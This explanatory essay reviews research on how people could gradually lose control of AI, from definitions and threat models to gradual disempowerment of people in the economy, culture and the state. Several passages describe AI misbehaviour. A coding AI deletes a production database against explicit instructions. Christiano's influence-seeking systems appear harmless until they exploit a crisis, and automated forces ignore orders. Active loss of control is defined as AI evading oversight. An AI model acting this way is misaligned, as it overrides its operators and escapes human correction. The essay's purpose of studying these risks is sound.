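# Losing control of AI gradually, then suddenly: how the causes accumulate and why interventions are hard to choose

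## What it means to control AI, and to lose control

People have lost control of artificial intelligence (AI) when they can no longer prevent, limit or reverse outcomes they do not want from it. Many accounts describe this loss as a single event, in which a very capable system escapes its operators or turns against them. Other researchers expect people to hand over decisions and skills in many small steps while their oversight (the ability to see what AI systems do, judge it and correct it) weakens, until control fails quickly and perhaps permanently. This view has five premises: contributing factors accumulate, they strengthen one another, slow change can end abruptly, correction may come too late, and it is hard to identify which intervention would work at any given moment.

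Writers on the risk have seldom spelled that idea out, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. Their own definition draws on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A gambler who means to win the lottery without cheating is not in control either, because the goal is possible but the gambler has no reliable way to reach it. Whoever sets the goal is an "entity", which may be a person, a company or something as loose as a research community. The entity's means of reaching the goal is a "system", which can consist of machines, people or both. The definition is wider than an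 engineer's because it allows a schoolteacher or a government to be in control without operating a machine.

### Four requirements and a hospital

Chin and colleagues set four requirements for control. An entity must be able to set goals and change them. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. And if parts of the system have goals of their own, those goals must agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

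An invented case shows what each requirement contributes. A hospital hands an AI system the job of triage, which means sorting emergency patients by urgency. The system ranks patients by their symptoms and vital signs, and the nurses follow its ranking. The hospital's goal is that nobody comes to harm while waiting. As long as the hospital meets all four requirements, it controls triage, even though no human ranks the patients.

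The hospital can also lose control by losing the ability to change its goals. When an infectious disease spreads through the city, the hospital wants to keep contagious patients apart as well as rank them by urgency. However, the supplier built the system for urgency alone, a replacement would be very expensive, and the staff have reorganised their work around the old one. The queue still runs as its designers intended, but the hospital has lost control because it cannot act on what it now wants. Chin and colleagues describe goals becoming fixed around an expensive system as one of the ways AI can stop an organisation from changing course.

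The loop can break at any of its steps. If patients enter their symptoms on a touchscreen, and elderly people or those who speak another language enter less, the data will be consistently biased against them. The model behind the ranking may fit the patients of some other city. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a good regulator has to contain a model of what it regulates. Even when the ranking is right, treatment may come late. Chin and colleagues give the example of a doctor who correctly prescribes antibiotics, but a delay in obtaining them lets the infection spread.

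People's capacity to control an AI system can shrink while everything appears to work. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it faces. A hospital that uses AI to rank patients may cope on ordinary nights but fail when a train crash sends it eighty patients in an hour, or when the AI system goes down and nurses who have not ranked a patient in three years must do it by hand. Chin and colleagues report trials in which experimenters gave people an AI assistant for solving problems, then withdrew it without warning. On a fractions test, these people solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Fractions tests differ greatly from emergency care, but Chin and colleagues also cite a closer parallel, a study that linked endoscopists' continuous use of AI to a fall in the rate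 at which they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Capacity depends on authority as well as skill, so even experienced nurses lack it if the rules forbid them to overrule the AI's ranking.

The remaining element is alignment between the parts and the whole. If the supplier tunes the system to cut the average waiting time because the hospital publishes that figure, quick cases move up the queue and the average falls, but a patient with a slow internal bleed waits longer. A mismatch of this kind occurred when the Dutch authorities used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag "high-risk" welfare applicants. The system apparently picked out people by features related to nationality and income, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

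The requirements overlap, and Chin and colleagues accept that one failure can often fit under several headings. For example, a bad waiting-time target looks like misalignment to ward staff and a poor decision to the board. Some of the requirements also conflict. Nurses who are free to overrule the ranking will handle surprises better but depart from hospital policy more often. The list is therefore more useful for finding where control has failed than for counting causes.

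### Where the definitions disagree

Most other definitions focus more on the AI system than on people's goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The wording in its glossary is "no clear path to regaining control", which differs in meaning because a very expensive recovery may still follow a clear path. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control from the operator's perspective, as a system departing so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes.

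Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, prefer to grade cases. Severity is the number of people an event affects and how badly it affects them. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it is under way. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and could put an economic cost on 12. Using those costs they drew three grades:

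- "Deviation" covers events that do less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. They do not count it as loss of control proper.
- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

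Stix and colleagues plot severity and persistence on separate axes but use the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario falls on one diagonal line. Their graph therefore cannot represent a disaster that ends within a day or a mild harm that nobody can undo, and the early years of a gradual loss of control would look roughly like the latter. They concede that cost may be an imperfect proxy and invite better ones.

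The definition of loss of control matters legally because California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both give developers duties concerning it. One accident shows how much the definitions differ. A coding AI deleted an entire production database, the live data behind a working product, after being explicitly told to change nothing. The EU Code refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers the deletion, because the user failed to direct the system. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition does not cover it, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues, who discuss the case, classify it as deviation and argue that the Code's drafters cannot have meant to include anything so small. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, the answer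 would presumably depend on whether the operator could recover the data. By Chin and colleagues' account, the database's owner lost control of one goal, keeping the data intact, and possibly of nothing more important.

The definitions also give different results for the hospital, but the other way round. Suppose its nurses have forgotten how to triage, while the AI system follows every instruction and stops at the press of a button. The EU Code's wording does not apply, because nothing is operating outside anyone's control. Yet the hospital can no longer keep its patients safe without the system, and has no fallback if the system fails on a busy night. Chin and colleagues would call this a loss of control, but a definition that covers only the AI system's behaviour would not include it.

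### Passive and active loss

Two things that people can control underlie that disagreement. One is the AI system, which they can direct, correct and stop. The other is whatever they care about, such as a food supply, a fair trial or a safe emergency ward. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often assume that losing control of the AI system means losing control of everything else, without explaining how. They add that people can lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining anything. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence have lost some of their ability to do justice, though nobody has taken it from them. Several organisations can also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses run through programming interfaces, so one failure could affect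 many firms.

Control over an AI system also differs from alignment, the match between what the system pursues and what people intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims will stay controllable, but that developers might also keep control of a misaligned system if their safety measures are strong enough.

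In passive loss of control, people delegate decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust the results, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for people to oversee effectively, even though the AI doesn't resist oversight. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose oversight, either because someone designed them to or because training unintentionally produced that behaviour. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for the active form: the system must be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. The passive form requires none of these conditions. The deskilled hospital, for example, lost control while using a product that did what its buyers asked.

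Much of the systematic research concerns the active form. Bengio and colleagues cover only this form in their chapter on loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues also limit their work to it. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, which comes mostly from artificial tests, not the probability of losing control. The assessment covers systems only up to mid-2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it was too uncertain for their method. The idea of a gradual loss depends heavily on the passive form, particularly gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces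 them in those areas. These studies therefore provide little direct evidence for or against a gradual loss.

One form could lead to the other. For example, a hospital that has stopped checking its rankings will not notice when a system begins to falsify them.

### Whose control, and how much of it

Chin and colleagues argue that control always belongs to someone and applies at some level, so "humanity loses control" can mean more than one thing. In their example, the *Titanic*'s crew could have lost four watertight compartments and still kept the ship afloat, but the iceberg opened five and they lost the ship. Some passengers lost their luggage and did not arrive on time, but they survived, which was their more important goal.

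They also express this as a formula. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity controls a goal *g* if it has a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". It can therefore control *g* without controlling another goal *h*, even when *h* serves *g*. For example, a hospital loses control of the queue when its triage software crashes, but it still controls the safety of its patients if the nurses can take over.

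The formula treats control as either present or absent, but control comes in degrees, which the formula reflects only in the word "reliably". Chin and colleagues set no general threshold for reliability and leave the choice to whoever sets the goal. That is sensible for a thermostat, but in a slow decline people may disagree about whether control has been lost even when they agree on all the facts. Stix and colleagues describe a similar difficulty when they call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say, especially beforehand, when control is lost.

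Whether control has been lost depends just as much on whose control is meant. A government that uses AI to restrict what its citizens can say or do strengthens its own control and weakens theirs.

### Whether there was ever control to lose

Some critics argue that nobody ever controlled technology or society, so there is no control to lose to AI. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for this position and spend more time on a related one from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Watson and Brezovec consider control a fantasy because social systems reproduce themselves according to their own logic. In their view, outsiders can disturb a political system or a public debate but can never command it.

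Chin and colleagues agree that the critics are right if control means certainty. No goal is sure to succeed, no control loop is free of faults, no system can handle every possible disturbance, and anyone who relies on other people gives them some power. But a shepherd with a good dog can get his flock where he wants it without steering each sheep, and without the dog he may not be able to. People need a word for that difference, whatever their theory of society. Watson and Brezovec themselves recommend watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions instead of giving it orders, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control.

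The reply is weaker for humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity has no seat of authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and their institutions. They also allow an observer to infer an entity's goals from its behaviour. Together, these points make a loss of control at that scale very hard to recognise, because almost any future could pass for what humanity had been aiming at.

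The reply holds for particular institutions. The payments company Klarna shrank its workforce and credited AI chatbots. It then noticed that the quality of its customer service had dropped, changed its mind, and began hiring people who could still do the job. Klarna had a modest kind of control, which a company would lose if it became unable to do even one of those three things.

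## What "gradually, then suddenly" says about the path

In Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* (1926), Bill asks Mike how he went bankrupt. "Two ways," Mike says. "Gradually and then suddenly." Ciocia enjoys the line as a wisecrack in *New release*, an essay on the novel. In February 2026 an interviewer borrowed it for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on how people might lose control of an advanced AI model. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a co-author of the institute's report on that risk, told the interviewer that human oversight was already eroding and that the most dangerous case would be a loss so gradual that people noticed it too late. She and her colleagues are more guarded in the report. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but write that hard evidence of AI's potential for it does not yet exist.

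The comparison with bankruptcy works up to a point. Someone can overspend for ten years, paying the interest on old loans with new ones. Then one lender refuses, the others hear of it, and within a week they all want their money. The refusal triggers the ruin, but it would not have ruined someone with savings. Unlike a loss of control over AI, however, bankruptcy has an official date. The law also usually offers the debtor a fresh start, which people who fear an irreversible loss of control do not expect.

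### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Contributing factors accumulate. People hand decisions to AI, lose skills and tolerate small harms faster than they repair the damage.
2. The factors strengthen one another. Officials who check fewer decisions find fewer errors, for example, and so see less reason to check. This is reinforcing feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction.
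3. Slow change can end abruptly. Past some threshold, a single event (the trigger) can push a weakened system into a different state within days or weeks.
4. Correction may not come in time. By the time people agree to act, they may no longer be able to.
5. The effective intervention is hard to identify. At any given moment, people cannot easily tell which technical or political measure would keep them in control.

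Some who expect a slow loss accept only part of the list. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society even without any single transformative advance in AI. This argument depends on causes accumulating but doesn't require an abrupt end. The Institute for Security and Technology agrees that the loss starts slowly and that noticing it late is a danger. It is more hopeful about choosing when to intervene, and proposes a scale of warning levels to guide that choice.

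The fifth premise has two different defences. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that the source of the danger, AI that is good at many tasks, is also what people want. This makes the danger difficult to prevent at its source, so society has to rely mostly on later measures, such as managing how it adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh looks at individual decisions. Each choice to deploy one more system adds very little risk and brings a real benefit, and the threshold is probably vague, so caution never seems warranted for any one choice. It may be warranted for all the choices taken together, but people make them separately.

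If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The actual chance could be well above that because the premises are not independent. If the factors strengthen one another, for example, an abrupt end becomes more likely. Even if one premise is false, the future may not be safe. Without the third, people could still lose control at a steady pace, and without the fifth, they would know what to do but might still not do it.

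### Decisive and accumulative pathways

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, artificial superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe through "abrupt large-scale events". On the accumulative hypothesis, the risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and gradually weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to absorb a shock and recover.

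The hypotheses differ in cause as well as speed. A decisive catastrophe starts from one superintelligent system that affects everything and meets no effective resistance, whereas an accumulative one starts from many ordinary systems that each disturb only some parts of society. The accumulative path becomes dangerous when those disturbances combine. Kasirzadeh draws it as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries.

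Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as a clear example of the decisive view. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event and says that an existential one must be "the decisive moment of human history". But his remark can be read as a point about definition. The moment after which humanity can no longer recover is decisive, even if it follows fifty years of decline. Ord's wording rules out a catastrophe that is merely the sum of many bad things, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway is arguably more than that, because it ends in an unrecoverable collapse.

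Other papers make the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk even less clear. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a difference in speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists both kinds among the risks that emerge from AI's integration into society without any single system having to misbehave, so "decisive" no longer implies superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's own scenario for 2040 also ends with something close to a decisive event, a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. That would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so it poorly illustrates her claim that a modest disturbance could be enough.

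Her case is weakest on permanence. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic does show how fast trouble can spread, but it is weak evidence on whether the damage would be permanent, since most of what it disrupted later resumed.

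### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already described a slow decline with a fast end in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. The post has two parts, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The slow part is about measurement. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as less crime. For a while people notice the gap and improve the measures. As society becomes more complex, they need AI to do that too, but this AI also pursues something measurable. A police force might end up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. People do get richer for a time, so informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano suspects there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things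 have gone wrong.

The fast part also assumes that training sometimes produces AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. As long as institutions work, these systems gain most by being useful and looking harmless. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few systems fail, which worsens the shock and causes more failures. Christiano also imagines a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

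Kasirzadeh's collapse can happen without any AI that opposes people, whereas Christiano's "bang" is an active loss of control. Evidence that people are delegating too much therefore supports his "whimper" scenario but not his bang. Christiano gives a more definite reason than Kasirzadeh for thinking the damage would be permanent. People rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after the bang they would share the world with powerful systems that they probably could not get rid of.

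In the comments, Christiano conceded that the slow part might seem brief to an onlooker, and guessed that a takeover by force might follow on the order of a year after things went wrong. He also said that people would most likely solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing what happens if they don't. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought a long and worsening middle period was the least likely part of the story. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he argued, they would use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the harm. If they had already lost the power to undo it, the decline would continue until they had lost nearly all control.

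### Three meanings of "suddenly"

These accounts use "suddenly" in at least three senses. The situation may change fast, as in Christiano's chain of failures. People may notice the change all at once, even though little has changed recently. Or recovery may become impossible at some moment, the point of no return, whether or not anyone notices.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why people might notice late. A dangerous answer from a chatbot can be copied and inspected, but a slow change in how much someone relies on the chatbot leaves no such record. Causes are also hard to separate. If someone grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may be the cause, or loneliness may be why they use it. Researchers also have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period to measure a slow change, while testing a single answer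 requires much less. They offer this as a reason to run long studies, and say that repeated use of AI has not been shown to be harmful in general. Their argument makes a late realisation plausible, but the realisation need not be sudden, and in the slow part of Christiano's account it never fully comes.

The point of no return is the hardest of the three to locate. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated all their work. People could not reverse the arrangement because they would have no alternative, and because the system could stop them if they tried. Both obstacles could develop gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale also suggests a gradual loss of control. At Level 3 people can still correct course, but at Level 4 that ability "may start to break down", according to co-author Ritika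 Verma.

Each meaning of "suddenly" needs different evidence. Records of outages, prices or deaths can show that a change was fast, and surveys can show when people noticed it. Identifying a point of no return requires knowing what would have happened if people had tried something else, which no record can show. Historians still disagree about when particular wars became unavoidable, even though they know how those wars ended.

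### The earlier transition

The computer scientist Stuart Russell places the important moment even earlier. In the *Noema* magazine article *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports the argument Russell made on Nils Gilman's podcast *Futurology*. Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition" after which people no longer have a say in what happens. He says an earlier transition, which is much harder to see, occurs when the time left until people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the control problem.

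Let *L* be the time left on the present course and *S* the time that a solution still needs. The earlier transition happens when *L* falls below *S*. Suppose *L* is ten years and *S* is eight, but competition limits researchers to half a year's worth of the necessary work each year. After four years, *L* and *S* are both six. From then on, people will lose control before they find the solution unless something changes, even though nothing visible happened at the transition.

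Russell reports that most of the people he talks to think this point has already passed, but this is an impression from his own conversations, and nobody can measure *L* or *S*. Gardels writes that, in Russell's view, AI has crossed the loss-of-control threshold, though in the passage he quotes, Russell says this only of the earlier transition. Russell adds that such transitions are "not sharp".

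Passing the earlier transition means that the present course ends badly, but people may still be able to change it, so the transition is also not strictly a point of no return. A pause in AI development would lengthen *L*, and more researchers, or AI systems that help with the research, might shorten *S*.

### Ten years at a ministry

These moments can be far apart. Suppose a ministry that pays housing benefit employs 2,000 caseworkers. In year one it buys an AI system that drafts decisions for them to approve. By year three the system approves simple claims by itself, and the ministry stops replacing caseworkers who leave. With fewer people checking, recorded errors fall, and the minister takes this as a reason to delegate more. In year seven parliament votes to treat carers more generously, but the supplier says the change will take eighteen months and cost a great deal, and the minister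 quietly shelves it.

One weekend in year ten, the tax office changes the format of its income records. The system misreads them and stops payments to 300,000 households. The 100 remaining caseworkers can each process eight claims a day, so they would need 375 working days to clear the backlog. If households can manage without the money for six weeks (30 working days), the ministry needs 1,250 caseworkers to clear it in time.

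The ministry lost the ability to cope with a failure of this size in year five, when the number of caseworkers dropped below 1,250, probably because someone retired. It could still have hired and trained more people, but if training takes two years, its last chance to do so in time passed in year eight. This was Russell's earlier transition on a small scale, and the ministry could not have recognised it, because nobody knew that the failure would come in year ten. When it came, the situation changed fast over that weekend, and everyone noticed on Monday.

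The answer also depends on whose control we mean and at what level, as Chin and colleagues argue. Caseworkers lost control of simple claims in year three. Parliament lost some control of policy in year seven, when it voted for a change and did not get it. The households had never controlled much. If the goal is to keep poor households paid whatever happens to the software, year five is the best answer.

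But if the ministry can tell the banks to repeat last month's payments, the weekend is only an embarrassment, the caseworkers have time to sort out the claims, and the dates in years five and eight hardly matter. Whether there was a point of no return depends on which interventions exist, including ones nobody has thought of yet. In year five, an official asked to protect the ministry might have proposed more staff, a stricter contract or better tests of incoming data. A one-page rule for repeating payments in an emergency would have seemed less serious than any of these.

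### What would count against the view

A slow path is also an argument for optimism. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues opposing arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that people will build advanced AI step by step and develop safety controls as they go. Both sides can therefore agree that change will be gradual, but they disagree about whether people learn from small failures. Klarna did when it returned to human customer service. Vredenburgh's main example, the banking system before a financial crisis, shows how that learning can fail to happen. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures never became visible enough to prompt stricter rules. If AI failures usually lead to lasting repairs, the first premise is doubtful, and the fourth probably is too.

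In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the second premise. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, relies entirely on reinforcing feedback and leaves out balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a response that opposes it. People organise against technologies that threaten them, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ, and the European Union's labour protections might absorb a shock that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

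The criticism is right about emphasis but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's zigzag includes recoveries, and she treats the point at which balancing feedback can no longer contain a crisis as an open question. Jedlička's history only partly supports the criticism, because resistance counts against the view only if it changes the outcome, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off an abrupt social upheaval without a slow loss of control leading up to it.

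Evidence against the remaining premises would be slow to collect, though it is easy to describe. If institutions that depend heavily on AI got worse at a steady rate and then levelled off, we would have little reason to expect an abrupt end. If people repeatedly restored control after serious failures, correction would seem less likely to come too late. The fifth premise would be weaker if one measure, such as keeping enough trained staff to work without AI, helped in nearly every kind of failure.

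People who hold this view risk counting everything in its favour. A quiet decade fits, because the factors may be accumulating unseen, and so does a disaster. They can avoid this only by saying beforehand what a healthy institution should be able to do, and then checking whether it can. Vredenburgh notes that central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and that comparable methods for assessing society's vulnerability to AI still need work. The invented ministry could have run a crude stress test in any year by switching the system off for a week and counting the unpaid claims.

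## How people could lose influence over institutions

Employers, governments and broadcasters serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a television channel needs viewers. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes explicit ways of steering institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot work without them. That influence keeps institutions from straying too far from what people will put up with. A factory owner who needs 500 workers has to offer them something, even if the law doesn't require it.

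If AI replaces the people an institution relies on, its owner loses the reason to offer them influence. This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps its staff when AI is cheaper has to charge more than its rivals and loses customers. A state that insists on human analysts may fall behind a neighbour that uses AI. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) calls the outcome "systemic control loss", in which the most powerful groups have handed over most of their decisions to AI.

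All this assumes that AI becomes better or cheaper than people at almost everything. Jedlička points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped before AI reached that point, the people who did the remaining tasks might gain influence, because everyone else would be waiting for them. Bales also acknowledges that higher productivity could raise the demand for human work or create new kinds of it, as computers created IT support.

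### The economy

People influence the economy through their work and their spending. Most of them get their spending money from wages, so when companies stop needing their work, their influence as customers shrinks too. Companies then do better by selling to whoever has the money, such as the owners of AI or other companies that want chips and electricity.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, even if they live better than before. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure what they need.

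Suppose people buy 70 of every 100 units that an economy produces. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and people buy 140 units out of 1,000. They are twice as rich, but their share of demand has fallen from 70% to 14%, so companies have less reason to care what people want. People can also end up worse off in absolute terms if they must compete with the AI economy for scarce things. For example, if housing, food and electricity used to take half of people's income and now cost four times as much because data centres need the same land and power, they use up all of the doubled income.

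*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will first compete with teams that combine people and AI, rather than with AI working alone. Such a team might replace people because it works faster, even if its output reflects human values less well. For example, a publisher whose editors accept most of an AI system's suggestions could publish three times as many books, though none would be quite what the editors would have chosen.

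### Culture

Ideas have so far needed human minds to hold and spread them, which gives people an influence over culture that they rarely notice. Someone invents a song, a rumour or a moral rule, and other people repeat it or drop it. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out, though it can do a lot of damage first.

AI weakens people's influence over culture because it can both produce culture and replace the audience. A hotel might rewrite its description for the AI agents that book rooms and stop caring how it reads to guests. If enough of the audience is AI, material can spread whether or not it benefits people. The loss of influence is relative if people still enjoy their own films and jokes but account for little of what circulates. It becomes absolute if the culture around them harms them or they can no longer understand it.

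The role of culture is the most speculative part of the argument. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter accepts that AI will supply better-tailored content and artificial friends, but doesn't see how this would fool everyone about the state of the world. People's share of culture could shrink without anyone being fooled. But culture would have to mislead a great many people to explain why they don't resist their other losses. The commenter reasonably asks for more concrete scenarios and evidence.

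### The state

Citizens can influence a state without voting because they pay for it, staff it and fight for it. Tax officials can deliberately work slowly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that could collect its revenue from AI companies and use AI for administration and policing would be much less vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other natural resources and so has less need to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues use it to show how a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' productivity can neglect them. Political scientists still disagree about how much of this neglect oil causes. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison also understates the problem, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and clerks, whom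 AI could replace.

An invented country shows what a similar change could mean with AI. Its government taxes wages, the profits of AI companies, and other things such as sales and property. Over fifteen years its revenue, in billions of crowns, changes like this:

| Source of revenue | Year 0 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 (60%) | 24 (15%) |
| AI profits | 5 (5%) | 96 (60%) |
| Everything else | 35 (35%) | 40 (25%) |
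| Total | 100 | 160 |

In year 0, a month-long general strike costs the treasury a twelfth of its wage taxes, or 5 billion crowns, 5% of the year's revenue. In year 15, the same strike costs 2 billion, or 1.25%, and much of the economy carries on without the strikers. If four companies of equal size earn all the AI profits, each pays 24 billion in tax, as much as all the country's workers together, so the finance minister will probably respond to the companies before the workers.

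So ignoring its workers costs the government's budget much less, and the government has more to fear from upsetting an AI company. This doesn't mean it will treat its citizens worse. It has 60% more to spend on them, and its ministers may still face elections. If the citizens' pension fund owns half of the four companies, they may also have a say in how the companies behave.

The wage figure can also understate the change. Some of the 40 billion from "everything else" is sales tax. If citizens have lost their wages and live on benefits, the sales tax they pay is partly money the state gave them, so the state depends on their spending less than it appears to.

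### Three kinds of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, which help describe what the citizens of this country have lost. He defines them for a takeover in which AI systems actively seize power, but they are also useful for understanding a gradual loss.

- **Domination** is being under someone's illegitimate power. Power over others need not be illegitimate. A basketball coach decides how the players train, but they have agreed to it and it serves their interests.
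- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Under Bales's narrow definition of disenfranchisement, humanity would not be fully disenfranchised if a single human dictator still determined the course of civilisation, however miserable everyone else was. Bales also leaves out cases in which people still make the decisions but AI has shaped what they want. He thinks these cases raise similar problems, and much of the worry about culture is about them.

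In year 15, the invented country's citizens are not incapacitated, since they may live very comfortably. They are dominated if the government can use its AI police against their interests and they cannot hold it to account. Humanity is not disenfranchised while ministers and shareholders make the important decisions. For humanity to be disenfranchised, they would have to lose their influence too, and a fall in the value of ordinary people's work doesn't explain why they would. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

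### Votes, property and loyal AI

Voting rights don't depend on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they turn out to vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that voting can persist as a formality while it decides less and less. For instance, a newly elected government might find that it cannot run its ministries without the AI systems it promised to remove. Pensioners are also an imperfect test because they live among workers, often including their own children, on whom the state still depends. There is no precedent for how a modern democracy would treat voters if it needed hardly any of them for anything except their votes.

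People might also gain influence if they became richer. They would have more free time for politics, and AI could give each of them something like a lawyer and a lobbyist. This advice would help them run their own lives, but it would help less in a contest over public policy, where a company could buy a thousand times as much of it.

Property is a harder problem for the argument. The commenter who doubted the cultural part expects AI-run companies to pass most of their surplus to shareholders, as companies do today, and asks how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power. A co-author of the paper answered, "I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing," and added that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. This didn't persuade the commenter, because ignorant shareholders do quite well at present. But they rely on courts,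 auditors and regulators to protect them, and those institutions may also come to depend on AI. The co-author also expected the commenter's assumption about AI rights to fail first. If AI systems could own what they earned, shareholders would have no claim on it.

People could lose influence even while keeping their property. Another commenter quotes Paul Christiano's example of a world in which an unaligned AI has 1% of the resources and people have 99%. The AI spends all its resources on gaining influence over the distant future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs that way and enjoy the rest. The AI ends up with roughly 10% of that influence. Christiano considers this a one-time loss, which a majority could partly recover by taxing savers.

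Most people own little capital, so property would protect them only if someone redistributed it. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution makes the state responsible for protecting people. People who once had some influence over their employer would depend entirely on a government with less reason to listen to them. Redistribution could still help, but the payments would be secure only while voters had the power to insist on them.

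Another objection is that AI that serves its users would defend their interests. One commenter doubts that the scenario is plausible if developers can make each AI system do what its designers intend without much extra cost. People who don't want to lose their influence could ask their AI whether they are about to, and what to do about it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its specification. A thousand AI systems that each raise one company's profits as instructed would have no instruction to keep ordinary people influential unless someone wanted that and paid for it.

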